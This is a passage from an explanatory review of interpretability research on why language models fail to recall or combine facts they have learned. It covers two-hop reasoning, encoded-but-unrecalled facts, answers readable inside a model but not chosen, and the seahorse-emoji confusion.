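| Llama 2 13B | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 63% | 62% |

In these cases, the weights contained enough information for the right answer, but an ordinary run did not use it. A question counted as a success if back-patching worked for any pair of a later and an earlier layer, and a model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs, so the percentages are not accuracies that a user could obtain. Some successes may have come from disturbing a wrong answer that had only a small lead, without a second lookup. Biran and colleagues do not present back-patching as a practical method, since nobody knows in advance which layers to choose.

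Experiments with small models suggest why later layers might be unable to do the second lookup. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts and on two-step questions that used only some of them. After long training, the model could answer new two-step questions if the second fact had appeared in the two-step training. If the model had learned the second fact only as a separate fact, accuracy stayed near chance, however well it knew that fact.

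They attribute this to the lower and upper layers doing different things. When the model answers a one-step question, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into an output. A single linear map could reproduce almost everything after layer 5. In a two-step question, the upper layers instead receive the bridge entity and must look up something about it, which one-step training never required.

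Two changes to the model supported this explanation. Further training of the upper layers on single facts, given as internal states, greatly improved results on the cases that had failed. A looped design, in which the upper four layers share weights with the lower four so that a state passes through the same lookup layers twice, also improved them greatly. Back-patching does something similar in an ordinary model.

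Two-step questions may be hard partly because the bridge entity, such as "Texas", is an output in the first fact and an input in the second. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) notes that simple two-step training never forces a model to treat a token it predicts and the same token in its input as one thing. When the researchers added examples in which the model only had to repeat the bridge entity, it could combine facts in ways it had not been trained to. This is one of the few results that connect a factual failure to the relation between input and output representations.

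It is less clear how well this applies to large models. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that, without writing out the steps, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o could not combine two invented facts learned in fine-tuning, but could combine an invented fact with a real one. Perhaps real facts are available to more layers because they occur in varied contexts.

Some models struggle with two-step questions even when they don't have to recall anything. In an experiment from *Physics of Language Models* (2026), the prompt gave three people's birth years and stated which other people were born in the same years. The question asked for the birth year of one of those others. Models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, did not reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing. Because the prompt supplied both facts needed for the answer, the failure lies in combining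 them.

### Answers that appear before the intermediate step

Longer chains fit a strict sequence of lookups less well. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, examined questions with up to four steps in GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. For two-step questions, they found the same order as Biran and colleagues. But for four-step questions in Llama 3, the final answer was first readable at the end of the prompt around layer 4.2, before the first bridge entity became readable at the subject, around layer 5.6.

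Liu and colleagues conclude that the context as a whole can bring up likely answers before the model has worked out each step. In GPT-J, disturbing these early states at the end of the prompt lowered the probability of the right answer more than disturbing the states at the subject did. In the stronger Llama model, disturbing the states at the subject had the larger effect. But an early answer need not reflect any chain of facts. If a question ends by asking for a continent, a model can bring up the right one early just because there are few continents.

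Models often failed to combine facts they knew separately. Llama 3 failed on 41% (420 of 1,029) of the two-step questions for which it had answered every component correctly. With four steps, it failed on 59%. For GPT-J, the figures were 56% and 81%. In the failed cases, the early layers recalled the later entities in the chain less strongly, and the final answer often did not score higher than the bridge entities in the later layers. Liu and colleagues therefore attribute the failures to both weak recall and weak extraction, whereas Biran and colleagues emphasise a lack of remaining layers.

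Writing down the intermediate answer avoids the problem under either explanation. If a model first writes "Dallas is in Texas", the word "Texas" becomes part of the input and passes through every layer. The second question then works like an ordinary one-step question.

### Facts that current models can complete but not recall

Written reasoning also helps with questions that need only one fact, which suggests that current models often fail to recall facts they have learned. Nitay Calderon and colleagues at Google Research and the Technion tested this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* with the WikiProfile benchmark, which has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One of these facts is that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club.

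The benchmark first tests whether a model has "encoded" a fact. In one task, the model sees the Wikipedia text up to the point just before the answer and has to continue it. In the other, a question replaces the last sentence of that text. The passages are about 100 words long on average, and Calderon and colleagues chose answers that would be hard to guess from them. The model responds eight times to each task, and a second model grades the responses:

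grade = correct responses ÷ (correct + incorrect responses)

A fact counts as encoded if the model scores above 0.5 on at least one of the two tasks without written reasoning. It counts as known if the model, no longer shown the article, scores above 0.5 on all four further questions, two in the original direction ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?") and two reversed ("Which band played their first gig at the Boardwalk?").

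Calderon and colleagues ran the benchmark on 13 models, with and without written reasoning, and graded more than 4 million responses. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts. Yet these models failed the stricter test on 26 to 34% of those facts without reasoning, and on 11 to 12% with it.

Model size mainly affected how many facts a model encoded. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Over the same range, a growing share of errors involved facts that the model had encoded but could not recall.

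Rare facts were much harder to recall than to complete. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Without reasoning, it could recall 84.6% of the encoded popular facts but only 63.3% of the encoded rare ones. Reversed questions were also harder for every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash. Rewording a question without reversing it had no significant effect.

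Reasoning helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 percentage points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones, which reduced the gap from 9 points to 2. Models designed for reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded.

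### Why writing before answering helps recall

Reasoning can help a model recall a fact even when the question, such as where a band first played, doesn't need to be broken into steps. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-32B and two versions of Gemini 2.5 with reasoning switched on and off. They measured how often at least one of up to 100 sampled answers was correct. Reasoning increased this share in every model and nearly doubled it in some cases, so it brought up answers that the model almost never gave without it. Questions labelled as complex didn't benefit noticeably more than simple ones, although the set contained few complex questions.

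Writing out reasoning helps partly because it gives the network more computation. To test this effect apart from the reasoning's content, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on single answers rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, which has difficult factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, which has simpler template questions. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the gain did not come just from switching to reasoning mode. The benefit stopped growing at around 2,000 tokens on SimpleQA-Verified, and much longer filler made the answers worse.

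Without reasoning, the model gave 2019 as the year the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, but the correct year is 2018. It answered correctly with reasoning, though the reasoning contained little except the question and a plan to search for the answer. It also answered correctly after the long meaningless filler, but not after the short filler.

The other reason is that related facts can act as cues. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model had mentioned while reasoning, removed statements that gave away the answer, and added the rest to the prompt with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the improvement in the 100-sample measure, while meaningless text of similar length did considerably worse. For example, the model could not name the tenth king of Nepal directly, but a list of the first nine led it to the right answer, Birendra.

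In terms of keys and values, the added facts change the state the model uses for its lookup. A question may match the stored fact too weakly on its own but match it well when combined with related facts. This would also explain why reasoning helps with reversed questions. Gekhman and colleagues noticed that the models often list candidate answers as they reason. Once a model has written "Oasis", it can use the stored link from the band to the Boardwalk in the direction it has learned.

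How much each effect contributes depends on the measure. Gekhman and colleagues attribute most of the gain to recalled facts. But they report that single answers on SimpleQA-Verified were 27.9% accurate with ordinary reasoning and 26.2% accurate with repeated filler. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 56.9% and 55.4%. If these figures are directly comparable, extra computation and reasoning mode together account for most of the improvement in single-answer accuracy, and the content of the reasoning matters more for finding rare answers over many attempts.

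Wrong facts in the reasoning can also lead the model to a wrong answer. Gekhman and colleagues used web search to check each statement in the reasoning. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of answers were correct when all the facts in the reasoning were correct, and 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Much of this difference arises because hard questions produce more errors in both the reasoning and the answer. Among attempts at the same question, those with false facts in the reasoning were still correct less often, but the difference was much smaller.

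Models do not necessarily reason in the way that best helps them recall facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models recall facts better when the prompt tells them to think step by step, an instruction they do not need for mathematics or programming. It also reports that reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, can improve recall.

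### Does "encoded" mean that the fact is stored?

Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded if the model can produce it when given a strong cue, such as a passage from Wikipedia. Passing this test shows only that the weights and the passage together are enough to produce the answer. The model may have linked "Boardwalk" to the wording of the passage rather than to the name "Oasis". It would then pass the encoding test but fail a short question that gives the name without the passage.

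Both encoding tasks ask for the entity that comes second in the text, so they test only the forward direction. A model that stored v_B k_Aᵀ but never v_A k_Bᵀ would count as having encoded the fact, and its wrong answer to the reversed question would count as a recall failure. According to Berglund and colleagues, however, the model lacks the link it needs to answer that question.

Calderon and colleagues argue that models know the link in both directions, because models that can choose from a list do at least about as well on reversed questions as on direct ones. But a multiple-choice question puts the name "Oasis" in the prompt, so the model can retrieve the band's first venue in the forward direction and check whether it matches the one in the question. Good multiple-choice results are therefore compatible with one-way storage.

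The large gap between encoding and recall also depends partly on how the tests count successes. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tasks, but as known only if the model answers all four recall questions correctly. Suppose that a model had a 90% chance of passing each of these six tests, independently of the others. It would appear to have encoded 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the facts and to know only 0.9⁴ = 66%, even though the article gave it no help. If the chance were 93% for popular facts and 86% for rare ones, the two groups would differ by less than 2 points in encoding and about 20 points in recall.

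Results for the same fact are not independent, so this calculation exaggerates the effect. GPT-5's rate of 82.9% on direct questions alone shows that reversed questions don't cause all the failures. The model may also have learned some of the facts in the gap only weakly, which would make them easy to complete from a long passage but unreliable in answer to a short question. Reasoning could recover many of these weakly learned facts too, so its success does not prove that the facts were stored securely.

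The objection affects conclusions about mechanisms more than practical ones. A model that completes the sentence about the Boardwalk has evidently learned from text about it, and can often answer the short question after further computation. For those facts, a developer has reason to try better prompts or training in recall before adding more documents. The Gemma 3 models would be good for tracing such failures to particular layers, because their weights are public and their WikiProfile results already show which facts to examine.

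## Correct answers that are readable inside the model but not chosen

The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. When asked which company produces the Volvo B58, Google's Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. Yet in *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier on the model's internal states, and the classifier ranked "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" above every wrong answer.

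Behavioural tests can show that a model completes a fact in one context and misses it in another, but they can't show how far the right answer scored below the chosen one. Measuring that gap requires the logits at the last step.

### How far behind the right answer is

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Valeria Ruscio and Keiran Thompson study this step for the first token of the answer. They write the selection margin as

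M = z_a − z_b

where z_a is the logit of the right answer's first token and z_b is the logit of its strongest competitor, counting only tokens that contain a letter or digit.

Ruscio and Thompson split the final state h into h̄, the average over all the test questions, and Δh, the difference between this question's state and the average. With u_a and u_b for the two tokens' output embeddings, the margin then has two parts:

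M = h̄ · (u_a − u_b) + Δh · (u_a − u_b)

The first part of the margin is the baseline, which shows which of the two tokens the average state favours. The second part is specific to the question. Suppose the model has to choose between Dallas and Chicago as the home of the blues singer Darrell Nulisch, and positive values favour Dallas. If the baseline is −1.2 and the question-specific part is +0.8 (both numbers are invented), the margin is −0.4. The model prints "Chicago" because the baseline favours Chicago by more than the question-specific part favours Dallas.

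### Reading the right token in failed runs

Ruscio and Thompson tested eight Llama, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 500 questions from PopQA, a dataset that includes many obscure people and works. They put three worked examples before each question because base models otherwise often begin their answers with filler. The models answered 14 to 28% correctly.

A run counted as a failure if the first token of the reference answer did not score highest. This rule also counted some acceptable answers as failures. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 7% of the failures began with the first token of another accepted name.

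Ruscio and Thompson then looked for the right token in the middle layers of the failed runs, using three readers: the logit lens, a version of the tuned lens (the tuned reader), and a probe trained on 1,500 other questions to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The token counted as readable if its best score in those layers was higher than the best score of every decoy. The decoys were up to eight answers to other questions of the same kind, such as other birthplaces. With eight decoys, random guessing would succeed about 11% of the time. As a control, they trained a second probe on randomly chosen "right" answers.

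| Model | Failures out of 500 | Logit lens | Tuned reader | Trained probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 358 | 36.0% | 42.5% | 30.2% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 423 | 27.2% | 38.5% | 28.1% | 13.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 383 | 41.8% | 41.5% | 27.2% | 13.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 399 | 37.3% | 39.3% | 27.8% | 11.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 409 | 23.2% | 33.3% | 30.8% | 11.2% |
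| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 426 | 25.6% | 37.8% | 30.3% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 403 | 25.8% | 40.2% | 29.3% | 14.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 369 | 38.5% | 41.7% | 30.6% | 10.0% |

The trained probe beat the control by 14 to 21 percentage points in every model, so some failed runs do contain information about the right answer. The logit lens had no matching control, and a common answer could outscore rarer decoys just because the lens gives common tokens higher scores. The readers also differed in which failures they marked as readable, and all three agreed on only 10 to 16% of the failures.

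The readable information affects the output. When Ruscio and Thompson removed the correct token's direction at the layer where it was most readable, the final margin fell by 1.4 to 3.5 logits, while removing a random direction changed it by less than 0.1. They consider this result provisional for the eight main models because repeated questions may have mixed up some of the records.

A model can also give a wrong answer when the correct one is in the prompt and readable inside the model. In an experiment from *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a model had to report a value from the prompt. When the model gave the wrong value, a probe could recover the right one from the last layer in 73.9% of cases, compared with about 2% by chance.

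### Raising the right token's score

To see what the right token lacked, Ruscio and Thompson edited the final state. They define the answer's support π as the projection of h onto the direction of its output embedding, û_a, which has length 1. The edit sets this support to a target T, the median support for right answers in the model's successful runs:

h(new) = h + (T − π) û_a

This change put the right token first in 83.0 to 92.2% of failures, while random changes of the same size did so in at most 0.6%. Setting the competitor's support to its usual level in successful runs put the right token first in only 2.6 to 7.6%. That edit does little to increase the right token's support, so other wrong tokens that were ahead of it mostly stay ahead.

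The experiment shows that more support for the right answer is enough to change the first token, but it doesn't show why that support was missing or that weak support causes most factual errors. The edit uses the right answer, which the model did not have when it answered. It sets the right token's logit to T times the length of that token's output embedding, whatever the model had learned about the question. The same method could probably make the model name Houston as Nulisch's home.

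Ruscio and Thompson paired each readable failure with an unreadable one that had a similar margin. When they used the logit lens to decide which failures were readable, the edit succeeded less often on the readable ones in all eight models, by 7 to 16 points. The difference was statistically clear in five of them. If the right answer had been nearly chosen in the readable failures, they should have been easier to repair.

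They could also predict which failures the edit would not repair. Moving the state towards the right token's output embedding changes the competitor's logit too, because the two embeddings are not perpendicular. The competitor stays ahead if

z_b + (T − π)(û_a · u_b) > T |u_a|

This held for 7.3 to 16.4% of failures, and the edit repaired none of them. The prediction follows from the arithmetic of the edit, so its success is not independent evidence about the original error.

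The first version of the paper reached a different conclusion because its code normalised the final state twice. For Qwen2.5 3B, logits calculated from that state gave the same top token as the model in only 16% of test cases, compared with 98% after the correction. The first version reported that raising the answer's support almost never worked in this model, and divided models into two types on that basis. The current version reports a 90.7% success rate for this model and withdraws the division. The prompts and the set of failures also changed, so the correction may not account for the whole difference.

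Success still varies between models. In five Qwen3 models, it rose from 47.0% at 0.6 billion parameters to 85.4% at 14 billion, with a slight dip between 4 and 8 billion.

### Common tokens start ahead

The average state favoured the wrong token in 66.9 to 82.1% of failures. On average, it gave the right token a logit 1.05 to 2.03 lower than the wrong one, depending on the model. A gap of 2.03 makes the wrong token about 7.6 times as likely as the right one. Common tokens tended to get higher logits from the average state, with correlations of about 0.50 to 0.57. The pattern persisted when Ruscio and Thompson calculated the average state from ordinary Wikipedia text instead of the questions.

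The negative baseline is partly a result of how the competitor is chosen. The competitor is the wrong token with the highest final score, and tokens that start with high scores are more likely to finish with one. The figures therefore don't show that the baseline caused two thirds or more of the errors.

Ruscio and Thompson tested its influence more directly by removing from the final state the direction most associated with word frequency. This moved the models towards rarer tokens and improved the margin, by 1.07 logits in Qwen2.5 3B and 0.29 in Mistral 7B. But it put the right token first in only 1.7 to 5.4% of failures, compared with 0.5 to 2.1% when a random direction was removed. In the Qwen3 models, it did no better than removing a random direction.

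A general preference for common words therefore explains few of these errors. Popularity can still contribute to them through the rest of the prompt, as it did for the overshadowed facts Zhang and colleagues studied.

### The same question in another format

A model can answer a question correctly in one format and incorrectly in another, for instance when "Q:" and "A:" replace "Question:" and "Answer:". Ruscio and Thompson searched 500 questions in each of the eight models and found 18 to 45 such pairs of runs per model, so changing the format rarely made this difference. But each pair keeps the fact and its popularity constant, and the successful run provides a state that the model produced without being given the answer.

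They copied the state at the final position, just before the last quarter of the layers, from the successful run into the failed one. This ranked the right token first in 55.6 to 88.9% of the failed runs. States from successful runs on other questions did so in at most 12.0%, so the copied information was specific to the fact. In these pairs, the successful run evidently had much of the information it needed to produce the right token before the last quarter of the layers.

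Transferring only the outputs of the late MLP layers worked in 50 to 90% of cases, against at most 9.7% when the outputs came from another question. Transferring late attention outputs worked in 24.4 to 64.0% of cases, but outputs from another question worked in up to 35.5%, and the difference was statistically clear in only two models. Transfers in the middle layers worked in 38.9 to 74.2% of cases. The results support a role for MLP layers at the answer position, but they do not show where the difference between the two runs began.

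### Substantial probability on the right answer

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, looked for correct answers that the model almost chose, using its final probabilities instead of its middle layers. Because an answer may have several accepted names, they added up the probabilities of all the names' first tokens. For a question about Saint Basil's Cathedral, "Saint" had a probability of 0.244, "C" 0.131 and "St" 0.115, for a total of 0.49, but the model chose "Mos", the start of "Moscow", with 0.312.

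Yeom and colleagues call an error a commitment failure if the right answer's first tokens have a combined probability of at least 0.2. They tested 18 Qwen and Llama models on 3,000 short questions each. The table shows six of the nine instruction-tuned models.

| Model | Errors | Commitment failures, share of errors | First token also wrong, share of errors | Mean probability of that wrong token |
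|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 2,751 | 16% | 2.9% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 2,117 | 32% | 6.0% | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1,908 | 41% | 6.0% | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,559 | 16% | 3.3% | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,018 | 33% | 8.8% | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1,659 | 47% | 10.2% | 0.49 |

The share of commitment failures rose with model size in both families at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.4. Their number also rose, from 453 to 777 in the Qwen models and from 401 to 780 in the Llama models, even though larger models made fewer errors overall.

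These figures overstate how often the right answer was available to the model. In about 80% of commitment failures, the model chose a first token that matched the right answer but then continued with something else, such as "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". The probability of "Adam" may have come from Levine rather than Smith. An answer that begins with "The" also counts as a match whenever an accepted name does, and "The" was a typical first token in the smaller Qwen models. Another of the paper's examples, "George Washington Carver" for "George Washington", should not count as an error under the paper's scoring rule, which accepts any answer that contains the right name.

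The clearer cases, in which the first token was also wrong, made up between 2.9% and 10.2% of all errors. In the instruction-tuned 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the wrong token in these cases was typically 1.65 times as likely as all the right first tokens combined, a difference of only about half a logit.

Yeom and colleagues attribute the trend with model size to instruction tuning. When the first token was wrong, its mean probability rose with size in tuned models but stayed near 0.30 in most base models. Yet commitment failures made up 42% of errors in the largest Qwen base model and 40% in the largest Llama base model, about the same as in the tuned models. Tuning seems to have raised the probability of wrong first tokens without greatly changing how often commitment failures occurred.

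Different spellings of a name split its probability among several tokens, as they did for Saint Basil's Cathedral. If this causes many errors, choosing the answer by the combined probability of equivalent tokens should help. But doing so recovered only 5.7% of the clearer failures in the largest Llama base model and 2.4% in its tuned version. For the largest Qwen model, the figures were 6.7% and 1.8%. In the large tuned models, the right answer usually had nearly all its probability on one token, but a different answer had a higher probability.

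All this evidence concerns short answers. For full-sentence answers, the paper's main text reports that the right answer had an average probability of 0.77 in wrong responses, but its appendix describes that probability as close to zero.

### Answers a model recognises but does not produce

The Volvo example is different from a near miss, because Gemma gave "Volvo Buses" almost no probability. To measure knowledge in such cases, Gekhman and colleagues compare every right answer to a question with every wrong one:

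K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher ÷ all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

In the published example, Gemma's candidates include two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The model's output probabilities ranked the right answer higher in 3 of the 8 pairs. Asking the model whether each candidate was true, and using the probability of "True" as the score, ranked 5 pairs correctly. The classifier, which received the model's internal state for the question together with a candidate answer, ranked all 8 correctly.

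Gekhman and colleagues say that a model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its internal states gives a higher K than any score based on its outputs. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they drew 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct answer if it was missing. A classifier that scored answers from the model's internal states had a K on average 40% higher than that of the best output score they tried. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, mainly because Llama was better at judging whether a proposed answer was true.

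In 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above all the wrong ones even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Choosing the sampled answer that the classifier ranked highest raised average accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. When the researchers added the missing right answers to the sampled ones, accuracy reached 32.0%.

The classifier can only score an answer it is given, so these results show recognition rather than recall. It was also trained on about 2,000 labelled questions of the same four kinds, so it may have learned what a plausible author or record label looks like. Comparing answers to the same question reduces this problem but does not remove it. According to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, such knowledge may not be confined to the internal states, since a better prompt might get the model to state it.

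The strictest criteria in these studies all give fairly small shares. All three readers agreed on 10 to 16% of failures, the clearer commitment failures made up 3 to 10% of errors, and fully hidden answers occurred in 9% of questions. The studies used different models and definitions, so the figures can't be added together, but none of them supports the idea that the right answer is usually available inside a model when it makes a factual error.

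### What follows a wrong first token

Correcting the first token usually does not correct the answer. When Ruscio and Thompson applied their edit during generation, the right first token appeared in 82.7 to 92.5% of the failed cases, but the full answer was right in only 30.5 to 38.0%. For example, the model could produce the right first name but go on to name a different person.

Even the lower figures do not show that the model knew the answer. If a country's name is a single token, the edit supplies the whole answer, and in longer names the first token is a strong hint. The many wrong continuations suggest that the model often lacked the rest of the answer too. However, Ruscio and Thompson edited only one step, so they cannot rule out that the later tokens also had support in the model, but too little to be chosen.

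A wrong first token may make recovery harder. In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026), Qwen2.5 1.5B continued each of 61 prompts 20 times, drawing each token at random according to its probability. For 27 prompts, it gave at least two right and two wrong answers. When asked for the capital of Myanmar, it gave the right answer, Naypyidaw, 3 times and wrong answers, such as Yangon, 17 times. The internal states before the first token were identical in all 20 runs of a prompt, so the random draw determined whether the answer was right.

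Akarlar then exchanged states between right and wrong runs of the same prompt, just after the first token. Inserting a state from a wrong run into a right one produced a wrong answer most often at layer 20, in 87.5% of trials. The reverse produced a right answer most often at layer 24, in 33.3% of trials. Averaged over all layers, the rates were 68.5% and 16.0%. Akarlar concludes that wrong answers are stable states that a model enters easily and leaves with difficulty.

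The experiment does not establish this, because corrupting a right answer and correcting a wrong one were not equally likely to begin with. Without any patch, the model answered correctly in only 10.4% of new attempts at these prompts. Many disturbances might therefore lead to a wrong answer, but Akarlar did not check this by inserting unrelated states into correct runs. Each layer had only 24 trials, and the paper selects the best of 28 layers. Different parts of the paper give rates from 12.5% to 33.3% for correcting an answer with one patch at layer 20. Only four of the 27 prompts were plain factual questions, while most of the others contained a false premise or an invented name.

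Longer answers give an early error more chances to spread. *From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) describes two experiments, one on false statements in the prompt and the other on what happens when someone corrects the first error in an answer. The second used 111 answers to obscure questions. In each answer, one of three instruction-tuned models, the largest with 120 billion parameters, had stated a wrong fact and then built on it.

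Each answer was cut off at the first wrong fact, the correct fact was inserted, and the model continued from there. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%, and the average number of later errors fell from 1.70 to 0.75. The new continuations were about as long as the old ones, so the models did not avoid errors just by writing less.

Sadi and colleagues tested whether this happened because the models could have answered correctly but were staying consistent with their own mistake. When asked each question again by itself, the models gave the right answer in only 2 of 111 cases. Inserting a different wrong fact also worked just as well as inserting the correct one. After the wrong fact, 60.8% of the continuations contained no later error, compared with 54.6% after the correct fact, a difference that chance could easily explain.

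Part of the improvement may come from how Sadi and colleagues chose the answers. They selected answers in which a further claim had followed the first error, so almost any new continuation would be likely to contain fewer errors. They also note that a new fact, true or false, may interrupt a story the model had built around the old one. Their data cannot separate these explanations.

For these questions, the first error reflects missing knowledge more than a failure to choose a known answer. But the questions were obscure, and 72 of the 111 answers came from one 7-billion-parameter model, so the result may not apply to better-known facts. Repeating the experiment with questions that each model answers correctly when asked separately would show whether a true correction helps more when the model knows the fact.

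## The seahorse emoji: an answer with no token to express it

A model's internal state can also represent something that no sequence of tokens can express. In September 2025, several chatbots told users that a seahorse emoji exists, printed another animal's emoji, and repeatedly corrected themselves. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, includes a horse, a dolphin and a tropical fish, but no seahorse.

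Know Your Meme's *Asking AI if There's a Seahorse Emoji* traces the first known example to a post from 8 October 2024. It attracted little attention until 6 September 2025, when a screenshot of ChatGPT's reply went viral on X. A later hobby project, SeahorseBench's *Seahorse Benchmark*, asked six other models the question and published some of their answers.

Kimi K2, an open-weight Chinese model, answered yes and printed a unicorn. It labelled the symbol a unicorn, then printed a horse three times, rejecting it each time, and finally stated that no official seahorse emoji exists. Qwen2.5 7B printed a dinosaur, assigned it to the "fish family" of emoji and ended its answer there. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b returned to the dolphin more than 20 times, although it had identified the symbol as a dolphin early on.

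These replies contain two different errors. The models claim that the emoji exists, and they print another animal in its place.

### The claim that the emoji exists

The opening "Yes" is an ordinary factual error. The model produces it before attempting any emoji, and "No" is available as a token, so the lack of a seahorse character cannot explain the error.

Many people make the same mistake. Emojipedia's *The Seahorse Emoji WAS Real (But Not the One You Remember)* (2026) calls this a Mandela effect, a shared false memory named after the mistaken recollection that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s. Unicode declined a proposal for a seahorse in 2018, and the emoji sets on early Japanese phones did not have one either. A 1988 Toshiba word processor did include a small seahorse, in the dragon's place among the zodiac animals, but few people who remember the emoji can have used that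 machine.

The AI researcher Theia Vogel (2025) considers two explanations for why models claim that a seahorse emoji exists (*Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?*, quoted in duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji*). Models may have picked up the claim from people who believe it, or they may generalise from the many sea creatures that do have emoji, as people perhaps do too. Asking models about missing animal emoji that nobody claims to remember would help to separate the two explanations. Know Your Meme records a similar breakdown over a dragonfly emoji, which favours generalisation, but the evidence is a single screenshot.

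Some models also give the emoji a Unicode number. Artificial Analysis' *Seahorse* shows eight answers, apparently from November 2025, to the request "Show me a seahorse emoji". Three correctly said that there is none. Three others each gave a different Unicode number, and those numbers belong to the deer, beaver and dodo emojis.

The wrong numbers help separate the two errors. The model had every token it needed to write "U+1F9AB", which takes only letters and digits, but the answer was still false. In a later test, Kimi K2.5 stated that Unicode had approved the seahorse in version 13.0, in March 2020, and gave the number of the bison. Unicode did add the bison in that version, so the details were correct for the wrong animal, much as a model may give an obscure person the attributes of someone better known.

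### From "seahorse" and "emoji" to a fish

Once a reply has begun "Yes, here it is:", the network has to produce the character. Spicker (2026), in *The Model Has No Seahorse*, reports that Vogel used the logit lens at this point and found that the state in the late layers combines "seahorse" with "emoji", as it would for an emoji that exists. The logit lens needs a model's internal states, so Vogel's evidence must come from an open-weight model. GPT-5 and Claude may work the same way, but an outside researcher cannot check this directly.

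The logit lens can only return tokens from the vocabulary, and none of them means "seahorse emoji", so a reader has to infer the combination from a mixture of tokens for the sea, horses and emoji. But a state that was undecided between a horse emoji and a fish emoji could produce a similar mixture. A more direct test would be to remove the part of the state associated with the sea and check whether the model then outputs a horse emoji instead of a fish emoji.

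Brian Huang, quoted in Science Surf's *Is there a seahorse emoji?* (2025), compares the combined state to word2vec, an older method that represents words as vectors and in which adding two vectors roughly combines their meanings. The final layer then scores the state against every output embedding, and the best match is a fish emoji.

A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose states and output embeddings have three dimensions, one each for "sea", "horse" and "emoji", and the final state is (1, 1, 1). Each candidate's logit is the inner product of its output embedding with that state.

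| Candidate | Sea | Horse | Emoji | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse emoji | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Fish emoji | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| The word "horse" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The word "sea" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Seahorse emoji, if it existed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Without the last row, the horse and the fish tie at 2, with a probability of about 0.37 each. Any small difference between models, or between two points in the same reply, can then change which emoji is chosen, which fits the variety of animals that users saw. The selection margin is undefined here because there is no correct emoji whose logit could be compared with the winner's.

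This step gives the highest score to the token whose output embedding has the largest inner product with the model's final hidden state. People often call this the "closest" token, but a long embedding can outscore a shorter one that points more nearly in the right direction. Many tokenizers also split an emoji into pieces. The horse face, dolphin and tropical fish emojis each take four bytes and share the first three, so a model may select the animal only at the last piece.

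Softmax keeps only the differences between logits, so the probabilities do not show how good the best match was. The tie between the horse and the fish shows up as uncertainty, but a tie between two acceptable answers would look the same.

### Why the corrections repeat

The mismatch enters the computation only after the model has chosen an emoji, when the network runs again on text in which a fish follows the words "the seahorse emoji is". Such text is likely to continue with a correction. In an explanation summarised by Know Your Meme, Jasper Hajonides van der Meulen points out that statements followed by corrections are common in training data.

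After writing a correction such as "that's a fish, the real one is:", the model has to predict the same character again. The claim that the emoji exists is still in the text, the model's internal state again combines "seahorse" and "emoji", and the model outputs another animal emoji. This account fits the transcripts, but nobody seems to have tested it, for instance by deleting the opening "Yes" halfway through a loop.

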